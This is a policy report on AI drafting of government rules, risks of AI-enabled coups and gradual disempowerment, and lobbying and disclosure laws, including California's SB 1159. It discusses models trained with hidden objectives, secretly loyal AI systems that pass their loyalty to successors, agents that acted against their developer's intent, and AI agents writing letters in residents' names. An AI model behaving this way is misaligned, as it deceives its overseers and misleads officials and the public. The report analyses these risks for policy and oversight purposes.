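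Agencies' actual use of AI may lag well behind their announcements. One federal technology official dismissed DOT's claim to be leading the government's adoption of AI as "very much a marketing thing". National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) reviewed the EPA's list of 82 AI uses and judged adoption "much more aspirational than real". Many current uses are routine, such as scheduling and document comparison.

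Outsiders can't easily tell whether an agency used AI to write a rule. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law, writes in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rules, and that AI-written text can pass undetected. People with grounds to challenge such a rule in court may therefore never learn that they have them.

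### One setting, many decisions

Suppose a state gives its 300 towns a free AI system that drafts building rules. The company that trained the model could tilt the drafts, as could the contractor who writes its standing instructions or chooses the documents it consults. A single instruction to treat higher construction costs as a serious harm would tilt the drafts in all 300 towns against requiring a second staircase. A builder who wanted the same result through lobbying would have to approach 300 councils.

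A small bias would be hard to notice because every draft would come with plausible reasons. Suppose the towns face 1,000 close decisions, and half would normally favour the builder. If the system raises that share to 55 percent, it changes 50 decisions. A reporter who checks 20 of the 1,000 would expect to find 11 in the builder's favour instead of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. She would need to check about 400 to distinguish a gap of five percentage points from chance, and she would also have to know that half was the normal share. Human drafters have biases too, but 300 towns with different drafters are less likely to share the same one.

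AI summaries of comments could mislead officials who write rules. If a tool marks awkwardly written objections as neutral, officials will underestimate the opposition. The tool may also omit the one comment that identifies a legal flaw, and officials won't know to look for it. Outsiders could also learn to tailor their comments to the software. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, agents gained influence over an AI drafter simply by writing longer messages.

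### Deliberate bias

Nobody seems to have shown publicly that a company tilted an AI system to change government rules, but experiments suggest that it could work. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The effect would probably be smaller on a rule writer, who knows her subject far better and has colleagues who read her work.

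Companies and governments already influence how models handle political subjects. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites Chinese models that refuse politically sensitive questions, consistent with China's content rules, and Grok, which Elon Musk and his company xAI have described as "anti-woke". These positions are public, but in May 2025 Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed quickly because the change was so crude. They would be much less likely to notice if a model slightly favoured cheaper buildings.

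Even experts may miss a hidden aim if they can't look inside the model. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. An agency that rents a model usually has similarly limited access.

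An elected government may legitimately tell its staff and its software to favour cheaper rules. A deliberate bias like this becomes a hidden-principal problem when it comes from a supplier, or when officials conceal that they asked for it.

### Bias that nobody intended

A model can also favour one side without its supplier planning it. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) warns that language models repeat biases and mistakes in their training material and tend to reinforce the premises of the questions people ask them. If an official asks for reasons to repeal a safety rule, the model may supply them without mentioning that the rule works. This tendency most helps whoever is asking the questions, so it could strengthen an agency's leaders against their own experts.

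Biased software contributed to a childcare benefits scandal that led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021. The country's tax authority used a system that scored benefit claims for risk and counted a lack of Dutch citizenship against the applicant. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The software was not a language model, and harsh laws and officials' own decisions caused much of the harm. Journalists, lawyers and members of parliament exposed what had happened, but only after years of wrong decisions.

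### Deference by busy staff

Neither kind of bias matters much if someone catches it. DOT's presenter said staff would correct Gemini's mistakes, and one employee concluded that their jobs would become proofreading. Since President Trump returned to office, the department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers.

Checking a draft takes much longer than generating it with AI. If an official spends 10 minutes on each page of a 200-page draft, she needs about 33 hours to check it. A colleague who generates a draft of that length every 20 minutes could produce 24 in an eight-hour day, which would take staff 800 hours to check.

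Experiments don't clearly show that officials will start approving AI drafts they have barely read, though it would be natural for them to do so. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants, including 1,345 civil servants. When advice conflicted with other information, participants followed it no more often if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert. But the advice was a short prediction, which took little effort to reject, whereas an official who rejects a 200-page draft has to find the time to write another.

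Deferring to AI isn't always a mistake. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that whether deference disempowers people depends on its effects, such as whether it distorts their view of reality. An official loses nothing by accepting a correct summary of a statute, but if she accepts a summary that leaves out the main objection to a rule, she may sign a rule she would have opposed. DOT could measure the problem by planting errors in some drafts and recording how many its staff find.

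### Why rulers have needed people who can refuse

Biased rules can do serious harm, but a later government can repeal them. Two works from 2025 argue that reliance on AI could lead to permanent changes.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A would-be ruler needs soldiers to take control and officials to run the government afterwards, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, for example, members of a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

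Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of n people, and each has a probability r of refusing or exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that everyone cooperates is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing an order, a group of ten will all cooperate 60 percent of the time, but a group of 100 will do so less than 1 percent of the time. A ruler who could replace 90 of the 100 with obedient software would raise the odds of full cooperation back to 60 percent. Real soldiers' choices are not independent, because they watch what others do before deciding. One refusal also may not stop an operation. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, and other commanders went ahead.

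The danger depends on AI becoming good enough to do the work of these soldiers and officials. Davidson and his co-authors identify three factors that would then make a coup more likely:

- *Singular loyalty.* A head of state could have military and government AI systems built to obey him personally, with nothing equivalent to a soldier's duty to refuse an unlawful order.
- *Secret loyalties.* Someone at an AI developer could train systems to serve him while they appeared to serve the government. If those systems helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. This would be a far more dangerous form of the divided loyalty that Lee describes in commercial agents.
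- *Exclusive access.* A few people in a company or government could have sole use of systems much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Their lead could grow if AI began to speed up AI research.

The three factors affect attribution differently. If AI forces are loyal only to a president, everybody may know whom they serve, but the principal behind secretly loyal systems could stay hidden until the coup had begun.

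Under one proposal, developers would train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit the systems for secret loyalties, and share the most capable ones among several independent parties. Training systems to refuse would restore part of the check that soldiers now provide, but only if the person giving the orders couldn't have the systems retrained.

### States that no longer need their citizens

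*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that nobody plans. It argues that citizens influence the state explicitly, through voting and public consultation, and implicitly, because the state needs them to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff its offices. A government that treats its people badly can expect to collect less revenue and to face unwilling soldiers and clerks who use their discretion against it.

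David Duvenaud, a co-author, applies this to the history of democracy. As Wiblin summarises his view, democracy came from competitive pressure, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger economies and armies. If AI did most of the work and fighting, a country could neglect its citizens without falling behind.

People could lose their say in government without anyone intending it. Governments would adopt AI because it is cheaper than staff, because rival countries have it, and because officials are more likely than software to take bribes or challenge their superiors. Each step could improve services. Elections could continue while politicians increasingly asked AI which laws to propose, how to write them and what existing laws meant. In the milder version of this outcome, people would still live comfortably. In the worst, they could no longer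 protect their basic freedoms or meet their basic needs.

The main historical comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, makes the same comparison but overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent oil money on public jobs and services, which helps keep people loyal without giving them much power. Kulveit and colleagues also note that rentier states use their wealth to keep key groups loyal.

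Norway is a partial counterexample. It was a democracy long before it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it remains one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of revenue. But Norway still relies on its workers and taxes them heavily, so its case doesn't show what happens when a state stops needing them.

*Position* argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after people who can't find work. The tax could pay for public services, but it would not restore citizens' bargaining power, because the money would still come from AI.

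### From one rule to lasting control

To get from DOT's drafting tool to either catastrophe, several things would have to happen:

1. AI drafts change individual rules in one party's favour.
2. The same tilt spreads through many agencies and governments.
3. Agencies lose the people and knowledge they need to work without AI.
4. AI replaces people who could refuse unlawful orders, including police and soldiers.
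5. Whoever or whatever is in control can defeat every attempt to reverse the change.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a similar path from delegated authority to permanent disempowerment and argue that each step needs its own evidence. Delegation alone does not show that permanent disempowerment will follow, because people may keep the power to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

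Courts are a strong obstacle to a badly written rule. Ascher explains that judges can set aside a regulation if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict the evidence. Current models make such mistakes, which challengers can point to in court. He also sees a reasonable but untested argument that an agency breaks the law if it merely proofreads a model's output. These checks work less well against a competent draft with a slight bias, since courts mainly ask whether the agency's reasons hold up. As models improve, fewer drafts will contain obvious errors, and challengers will still have to find out that an agency used AI.

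To concentrate political influence, a bias that survives in one rule must then spread to others. Federalism makes this harder, because states write many of their own rules and can buy AI systems from different suppliers. Rival companies and interest groups have reason to expose bias in a competitor's system. But this protection would weaken if most governments used the same few models. In its March 2026 policy framework, the White House asked Congress to override state regulation of AI, according to National Law Review. That could limit the safeguards states impose on developers, though it wouldn't necessarily stop states from choosing their own drafting software.

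Elections also interrupt the sequence, because a new administration can cancel a supplier's contract or rewrite a system's instructions in its first week. It can't replace lost expertise as quickly. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, describes a cycle in which institutions treat human judgment as a harmful delay, hand more decisions to AI, and so lose the skill to challenge them. DOT's staff losses show how quickly an agency can lose experienced people, though workforce cuts caused those losses, not AI. The department could still reverse them by hiring and training rule writers.

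Replacing soldiers and police with AI would be far more dangerous than replacing the officials who write rules, because the other checks on power depend on people who enforce them. A court order stops an unlawful act only if officials obey it, and a losing president leaves office only if enough people refuse to help him stay. State governors command their own National Guard units, though a president can take control of them in some circumstances. If AI could do all the enforcement work under one person's orders, courts, elections and federalism might fail together.

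No government is close to replacing its whole security force in this way, and using current AI to stage a coup would be risky. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 acted in a way OpenAI had not intended, and a coup leader whose systems did the same could lose control of his own plot. That risk is more likely to deter a careful plotter than a reckless one. It offers less protection against gradual disempowerment, in which unreliable systems could reduce human control without following anyone's plan.

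### Would people let it happen?

The final step, permanence, requires that nobody can organise effective resistance. Jedlička's main criticism of gradual disempowerment is that it treats society as passive. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, protest movements and political backlash. AI now often threatens skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier generations of workers. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

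This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI surveillance would let a government predict unrest and stop it before it puts pressure on the state. Resistance is therefore more likely to work early, while governments still need the cooperation of the people resisting.

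*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection. It is hard to see how the leaders of states and top AI companies could lose power unless their AI systems were misaligned, pursuing aims their makers didn't intend. If citizens' work lost its value, those leaders would more likely gain power at everyone else's expense. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition would replace leaders who kept people in charge with rivals who handed more decisions to AI.

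The objection offers ordinary citizens little comfort, because it replaces a world that no human controls with one that a few people control. Those people might be easy to identify, but that would be of little use if nobody could vote them out, sue them or refuse their orders.

Estimates of the risk of AI-enabled coups are largely guesswork, partly because no past coup plotters could replace their soldiers with software. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, the description of an interview with Davidson, estimates a 10 percent likelihood of such coups over the next 30 years. Spread evenly, that would be about one chance in 285 each year, though the risk would presumably be lower now and higher once AI could do a soldier's or an official's job. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to assign probabilities to their scenarios, several of which depend on abilities no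 AI system has yet shown.

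## Which laws reveal who is behind an influence campaign?

Voters can punish the people behind a policy, and courts can question them, only after someone has identified them. Without a subpoena, lobbying laws are the main way to identify them before a decision is made. But legislators wrote most of these laws for campaigns in which paid lobbyists met with officials. A sponsor who works through residents' letters or software often doesn't have to file anything.

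Suppose a company pays a consultant $100,000 to oppose a new rule, and he promises not to reveal the company's name. His AI agents find residents, write 20,000 letters in their names and send them to the officials who will decide on the rule. Whether anyone has to name the company depends mostly on which officials receive the letters, and hardly at all on the use of AI.

### Why the Supreme Court accepted disclosure

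The US Congress passed its first general lobbying law in 1946. The government later prosecuted Robert Harriss, a cotton broker, and several others for failing to report money spent on influencing farm legislation, including the cost of getting people to write to Congress. A trial judge held the law unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court upheld it five to three in *United States v. Harriss* (1954).

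Chief Justice Earl Warren reasoned that members of Congress face too many pressures to investigate each one themselves, and that if they can't tell where a pressure comes from, a special interest can pass itself off as the public. The law still allowed lobbying and required disclosure only of "who is being hired, who is putting up the money, and how much".

The justices saved the law from being too vague by reading it to cover only people who collected or received money to influence legislation through direct communication with members of Congress. But Warren's idea of direct pressure included an "artificially stimulated letter campaign", so the consultant's letters might well have counted in 1954, though they probably wouldn't today.

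### What federal lobbying law misses

The *Lobbying Disclosure Act* replaced the 1946 law in 1995. A lobbying firm need not register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less for lobbying in a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists is exempt if it spends $16,000 or less in a quarter. The consultant's fee is far above both figures, but he can still stay off the register. The duty to register begins only when somebody qualifies as a lobbyist, and he never contacts an official himself. If the residents agreed to the letters, the letters count as contacts made by the residents.

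If they never agreed, the government could argue that the letters are the consultant's own contacts. He would then count as a lobbyist if lobbying took up at least a fifth of his time for the company. If he works 100 hours for it in a quarter, 90 on product advertising and 10 on instructing the agents, lobbying takes up 10 percent of his time, half the threshold. Writing 20,000 letters by hand, at ten minutes each, would take more than 3,300 hours. The test is based on human hours, which AI reduces without reducing the number of messages.

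Congress once came close to covering campaigns like this. A 2007 Senate ethics bill would have required firms to register if they handled at least $25,000 in a quarter for paid efforts to get the public to contact Congress. It exempted appeals to fewer than 500 people and an organisation's appeals to its own members. Opponents, from the American Civil Liberties Union to the National Right to Life Committee, argued that the clause would burden groups that help citizens speak to their representatives. The Senate removed it by 55 votes to 43. If the clause had survived, the consultant would have had to name the company in any campaign aimed at Congress.

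Federal law requires more if the client is foreign. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 covers people who try to influence the American public on national policy for a foreign principal, as well as those who approach officials. The consultant might then have to register with the Justice Department within ten days, name the company, and disclose its role on the material he distributes. The act exempts some agents, including many who represent private foreign companies and register as lobbyists instead. Enforcement has also weakened. In February 2025 the attorney general told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign governments.

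### Canada and the European Union

Canada's federal Lobbying Act comes closer to what Warren described. It defines grass-roots communication as an appeal to members of the public to contact officials and pressure them, and the federal lobbying commissioner treats paid appeals of this kind as lobbying. A consultant must register within ten days of taking on the work, name the client, and disclose the use of grass-roots communication.

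He must also name anyone he knows to control or direct the client and to have a direct interest in the outcome. If Elm Holdings hired him to influence a federal decision, he would have to name the builder who owns it, if he knew about her. Consultants must register however little time they spend lobbying, so using AI to save hours would not help him stay off the register. The act doesn't cover letters to a town council, but provinces and some cities have their own lobbying rules.

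The European Union's Transparency Register also treats grassroots campaigns as lobbying, under a 2021 agreement between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Consultancies on the register have to list their clients and roughly what each pays. But registration is required only for certain kinds of access, such as a meeting with a commissioner. A consultant who only sends letters doesn't need those meetings, and the main penalty for breaking the rules is removal from the register.

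A newer EU regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025, may reveal more. It covers paid messages designed to influence legislation or regulation, as well as those about elections. An advertisement asking residents to oppose the rule would have to identify its sponsor and whoever ultimately controls that sponsor. It is less clear whether the letters to officials would count as advertising.

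Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers disclosure of AI use but not of sponsors. It has applied since August 2, 2026. Developers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect, though they received a few extra months to do this for systems already on the market. They must also design systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. That duty could apply if a European councillor wrote back to "Maria Lopez" and an AI agent answered.

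The article also requires organisations to disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. This duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, and a letter to an official probably doesn't count as a publication. A councillor could learn from an Article 50 disclosure that software wrote a letter and still not know who paid for it.

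### California's older rules

California had three relevant rules before 2026. The first is its bot law. *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the law forbids using a bot online to mislead a Californian about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. The law doesn't cover an agent that poses as a resident while writing to an air quality regulator, because the agent is neither selling something nor trying to influence an election.

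The other two are in the state's main lobbying law, the Political Reform Act of 1974. One bans faking public support, with or without AI. Lobbyists may not create a fictitious appearance of public opinion, or send state officials messages in the name of someone who doesn't exist or hasn't agreed, according to the Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 1736 (Pellerin)* (2026). Legislators extended the ban to lobbying firms in 1985, but a company that employed lobbyists could still arrange fake letters itself, as long as no lobbyist or lobbying firm was directly involved. Assembly Bill 1736 closed that gap and became law in July, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation 7.13.2026* (2026).

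Violations can bring administrative, civil and criminal penalties, but the state's political ethics commission has brought only one case under the ban. In 2012, a lobbying firm and a lobbyist paid a $2,000 penalty over a message sent in the name of a coalition that didn't exist. Such fraud may be rare at state level, and the elections committee's staff said in March 2026 that they knew of no evidence of a widespread problem with false names in California. But few people look for it, and officials who are fooled have no reason to complain.

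The third rule could reveal the client. Anyone who spends $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence state legislation or regulation generally has to report it, including money paid for a campaign that urges other people to contact officials. If the 20,000 letters went to a state agency, the company would have to report its spending even if it had never hired a lobbyist.

However, the Political Reform Act doesn't cover lobbying of city, county or other local agencies, which appear to include regional air districts. That may be why the public still doesn't know who paid for the Southern California emails. If the same campaign had targeted the state air regulator, the client would probably have had to file a public report.

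### How SB 1159 became law

Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced Senate Bill 1159 in February 2026, soon after the first reports about the Southern California campaign. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), the first version excluded AI systems, autonomous agents and robots from the meaning of "person", and of similar terms such as "member of the public", in six state laws on public records, state and local meetings, environmental review, rulemaking and political conduct. The bill's findings stated that these laws are based on the assumption that participants have consciousness, moral agency, judgment and membership in the political community.

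Cabaldon's practical concern was deadlines. California agencies have ten days to respond to a records request, and members of the public have a right to speak at meetings. He told the Los Angeles Times that "AI is not entitled to three minutes at the school board meeting", or to a response within ten days. Vacaville's vice mayor said AI-generated records requests were already slowing the city's responses to residents.

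The definition alone may change very little. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that no government agency now treats AI as a person, so the bill's effect was unclear. An AI agent that requests records normally does so for someone who still counts as a person under the law. The public records act also still counts a limited liability company as a person, so a program running one of Bayern's ownerless companies could try to request records in the company's name.

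One of the committee's amendments to the bill protects people who use AI to help them take part, including through assistive technology for a disability, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". Another prohibits knowingly using AI to claim falsely that a real person appeared before an agency, sent it information or otherwise dealt with it.

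The bill drew support from groups that disagree about much else, including the League of California Cities, the state's association of counties, the Bay Area's air district, police chiefs, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, and a teachers' union. *Bill to Stop AI Bots from Flooding Public Comment Moves Forward*, from the Office of Senator Christopher Cabaldon, also lists the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. City and county associations overstated some of the evidence, telling legislators that "many" people had denied sending the Southern California emails when the air district there had found three.

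The Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to 0 on August 13, and the Senate approved the final version by 37 to 0 a week later, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor approved it on September 30, 2026, and the Secretary of State filed it the same day as chapter 863 of that year's laws, according to the official text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). The bill had no urgency clause, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027. The final version no longer amended the Political Reform Act, but it also covered legislative records and coastal planning.

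### What the new law would do to the consultant

If the consultant's agents use residents' names without their permission, he breaks the new law. The section containing the ban doesn't set a penalty or specify who can enforce it, so prosecutors must rely on other laws, such as those against identity theft. If the residents agreed, he hasn't falsely represented anyone, and SB 1159 doesn't require him to disclose who paid.

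The ban also applies only to AI. If CiviClick is right that AI did not write the Southern California emails, the ban might not have applied to the campaign that prompted it, even if every name was false. The Los Angeles Times reports that CiviClick, which sells letter campaigns, supports SB 1159 and says its platform already complies. The company has little to fear from SB 1159 because it leaves clients' names confidential.

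Agencies may use a "disclosure verification tool" to check whether AI is present, but the tool will be of little use against letters. National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) explains that another new law, SB 1000, requires AI companies to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free tool for checking them. That list doesn't include text, so the tool might identify a synthetic resident speaking at a council meeting by video, but it would have no hidden disclosure to check in an email.

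Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. Oakland Privacy argued that officials would have no clear criteria for deciding which comments came from humans. To decide accurately, they would probably need to investigate the commenters, even though Californians can speak at a local public meeting without giving their real names. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could avoid an inconvenient records request by declaring the requester an AI system. Both groups said agencies could already narrow or refuse overly burdensome requests.

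The June amendments address part of this objection, since AI help is no longer a reason to ignore a resident. But they also create uncertainty, because nobody has defined an ordinary volume. A reporter who wants to compare how 400 cities use licence plate readers might have an agent send the same request to each. Each city would receive only one, but 400 requests in a morning is hardly ordinary for one person. If a city refused, she could ask a court to order it to release the records, but that would take her far more time than the request did. The law would be safer if it measured volume separately for each agency.

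### Federal proposals on computer-generated comments

Federal agencies have no equivalent of SB 1159. It is already a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency, which could cover comments submitted under stolen names. But that statute applies only in limited ways to messages sent to Congress. In May 2024 the House passed the Comment Integrity and Management Act, which would have required agencies to verify that a human was submitting each online comment. The Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended.

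This kind of check would stop simple programs, like the one a student used in 2017, but it wouldn't reveal a sponsor. The consultant could pay people to press the button. A company that openly used AI to prepare a detailed comment would also pass, as long as an employee submitted it.

In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on their procedures, recommended a more modest approach. For example, it said agencies should let people whose names were used on comments without their consent ask to have those comments removed from the website or made anonymous. This can protect people's names only if they find the comments. The Conference opened a new study in this area in October 2026, but its recommendations will create new duties only if agencies or Congress adopt them.

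### The 20,000 letters under each law

The table assumes that the residents agreed to the letters, that the consultant obeys the law, and that he and the company have no other contact with the officials.

| Law | What the campaign would trigger | Would the public learn the company's name? |
|---|---|---|
| US Lobbying Disclosure Act | Probably nothing | No |
| US Foreign Agents Registration Act | Registration and a notice on materials, if the client is foreign and no exemption applies | Yes, if it applies |
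| California's Political Reform Act | A spending report, if the letters go to state officials | Yes for a state decision, no for a local one |
| California's bot law | Nothing, unless the campaign concerns an election | No |
| California's SB 1159 | Nothing, since the residents really took part | No |
| Canada's Lobbying Act | Registration within ten days, if the letters go to federal officials | Yes |
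| EU Transparency Register | Registration, if the consultant wants certain kinds of access | Only if he registers |
| EU political advertising rules | A notice on paid appeals to residents | Yes, on the advertisements |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Detectable marks in AI text, and notice to people who deal with an AI system | No |

None of the rules written for bots or AI requires anyone to name the client. The laws that do are about money and paid representation, and they would apply just the same if students, rather than AI, had written the letters. A legislature that wanted to know who was behind AI campaigns could therefore do more by extending its lobbying law to grassroots spending and local agencies than by passing another AI law. This would still do little about a consultant willing to break the law, and even an accurate register doesn't help an official who has no time to check it before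 a vote.

### Anonymous speech and donors' names

American legislatures can't require all political speakers to identify themselves. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving off her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected her, because anonymity can shield unpopular speakers from retaliation and let readers judge an argument on its merits.

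A tenant who fears her landlord and asks a language model to help with an unsigned letter supporting the staircase rule is in much the same position as McIntyre. The consultant's client has a weaker claim to anonymity. The Court distinguished McIntyre's leaflets from lobbying, and noted that secret lobbying by people with direct access to representatives may create an appearance of corruption. The client is also hiding behind other people's names, while McIntyre only withheld her own.

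Federal appeals courts have upheld laws that make the sponsors of grassroots campaigns identify themselves, Minnesota's in 1985 and Florida's in 1996. But the Supreme Court has since become more demanding of disclosure laws. California used to require charities to give the attorney general the names of their largest donors, in confidence. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down the requirement because the state collected names from tens of thousands of charities and seldom used them to investigate fraud. A grassroots disclosure law would be easier to defend if it applied only to large paid campaigns, required them to name the clients who commissioned them, and exempted small donors and volunteers.

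### The right to petition

The First Amendment also protects the right to petition the government, and this can cover dishonest campaigns. In the 1950s, railroads hired a publicity firm to turn the public and state officials against the trucking industry. The firm made its material appear to come from independent citizens and civic groups. The truckers sued under antitrust law, which forbids conspiracies against competitors. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court accepted that the campaign was deceptive but held that antitrust law didn't apply to attempts to influence legislation. A builder's competitors would face the same obstacle if they sued over her staircase letters.

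But the Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that the Constitution does not oblige policymakers to listen or respond to members of the public. An agency can therefore probably refuse to let an AI agent speak at a meeting without violating anyone's right to petition, since the person behind the agent can still write or attend. Cabaldon presented SB 1159 to the Senate Judiciary Committee as a defence of citizens' right to petition, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing. He argues that people lose this right in practice if officials can't find their letters among thousands of automated ones.

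The argument is weaker if an agency discards a real resident's objection because it looks machine-written. Whatever the Constitution requires, the resident has a statutory right to comment in many proceedings, and SB 1159 now protects her use of AI. The agency would also have reason to be more suspicious of comments it disliked.

### Labels and political deepfakes

Requiring a label on every AI-written political message would raise a different problem, because it would force people to say something they would prefer not to. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past gifts had reached charity. The information was true and relevant, but the Court thought the state could publish it without making fundraisers recite it. A state could similarly publish who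 paid for a letter campaign in a searchable register, without requiring labels on the letters.

A label is easier to justify when it discloses a sponsor. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the labels that the Foreign Agents Registration Act required on foreign political films. An "AI-written" label would give officials less useful information, because it would apply both to a tenant who used AI to fix her grammar and to a consultant who used it to produce 20,000 letters.

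Recent rulings on political deepfakes suggest that courts will examine AI laws closely. California passed three laws on political deepfakes in 2024, and court challenges have blocked two of them. One of the two, AB 2839, restricted deceptive AI content about candidates and elections. It was challenged by Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video imitating Kamala Harris's voice. The law allowed parody only with a label, in letters so large that the label would have filled his whole screen. A federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025, ruling that the state had less restrictive ways to protect elections, such as answering false speech with true speech.

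The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. The social media company X argued that it violated the First Amendment. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a federal court struck down significant parts of it in 2025 for a different reason. The court ruled that a federal law limiting platforms' liability for what their users post overrides AB 2655. These rulings did not cover the third deepfake law, which requires disclosures on AI-altered campaign advertisements.

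SB 1159's ban on faking a person's participation is narrower than either blocked law. It applies to someone who knowingly deceives a government agency about who took part, and doesn't restrict what they argue. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, but the main opinion distinguished it from long-standing laws against lying to government officials and impersonating them. Counterspeech is also a poor remedy for a forged letter, because the resident named on it usually doesn't know it exists. The provision on "ordinary" volume is more open to challenge, particularly if an agency applies it to a critic who just writes often.

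## Can messages and agents be tied to real people?

California's SB 1159 makes it illegal to fake a resident's participation with AI, but a clerk with 600 emails about the staircase rule still has to find out whether anyone did. No tool covers all five things she might want to know about each email: whether a language model wrote it, whether a real person sent it, whether that person lives in the town, whether they agreed to this particular message, and who paid for the campaign.

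| Tool | Did a model write it? | Did a real person send it? | Do they live in the town? | Did they agree to this message? | Who paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text detector | Sometimes | No | No | No | No |
| Personhood credential | No | Yes, unless someone else is using it | No | No | No |
| Address check | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Asking the named sender | Only if they know and say so | Yes, if they answer | Often | Yes, if they answer | Rarely |
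| Agent identifier | It shows that an agent took part | No | No | No | It leads to the operator, who may not be the client |
| Lobbying report | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the law covers the campaign and the filer obeys it |

A town could combine several of these tools and still fail to identify the sponsor. A resident with a verified address who signed her own letter may not know that a builder paid for the phone call that persuaded her.

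### Detecting AI-written text

Text detectors are programs that estimate from the wording whether a model wrote a passage. The early ones were poor. One that OpenAI released in January 2023 caught only 26 percent of AI-written text in the company's own tests and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human text. OpenAI withdrew it that July. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English-language exam. On average, the detectors labelled about 61 percent of the essays as AI-written.

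The best commercial detectors have improved since then. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three of them with an open-source detector. The best one almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even on very short passages and on text that another tool had reworded to avoid detection. The open-source detector did much worse. These results cover 2025 models, so a buyer would need new tests for current ones.

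A detector with a low error rate can still harm many people when the batch is large. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of human writing as AI-generated, and residents wrote 15,000 of 20,000 letters themselves, it will mislabel 150 of their letters.

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) doubt that detecting AI-written text will be reliable against capable AI. Senders can alter a text until detectors no longer flag it. Some developers add a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can recognise, but a person who runs an openly available model can sometimes delete the code that adds it. Adler and colleagues also describe a deceptive network of fake accounts that only reposts what real people have written, so there is no AI-written text to detect.

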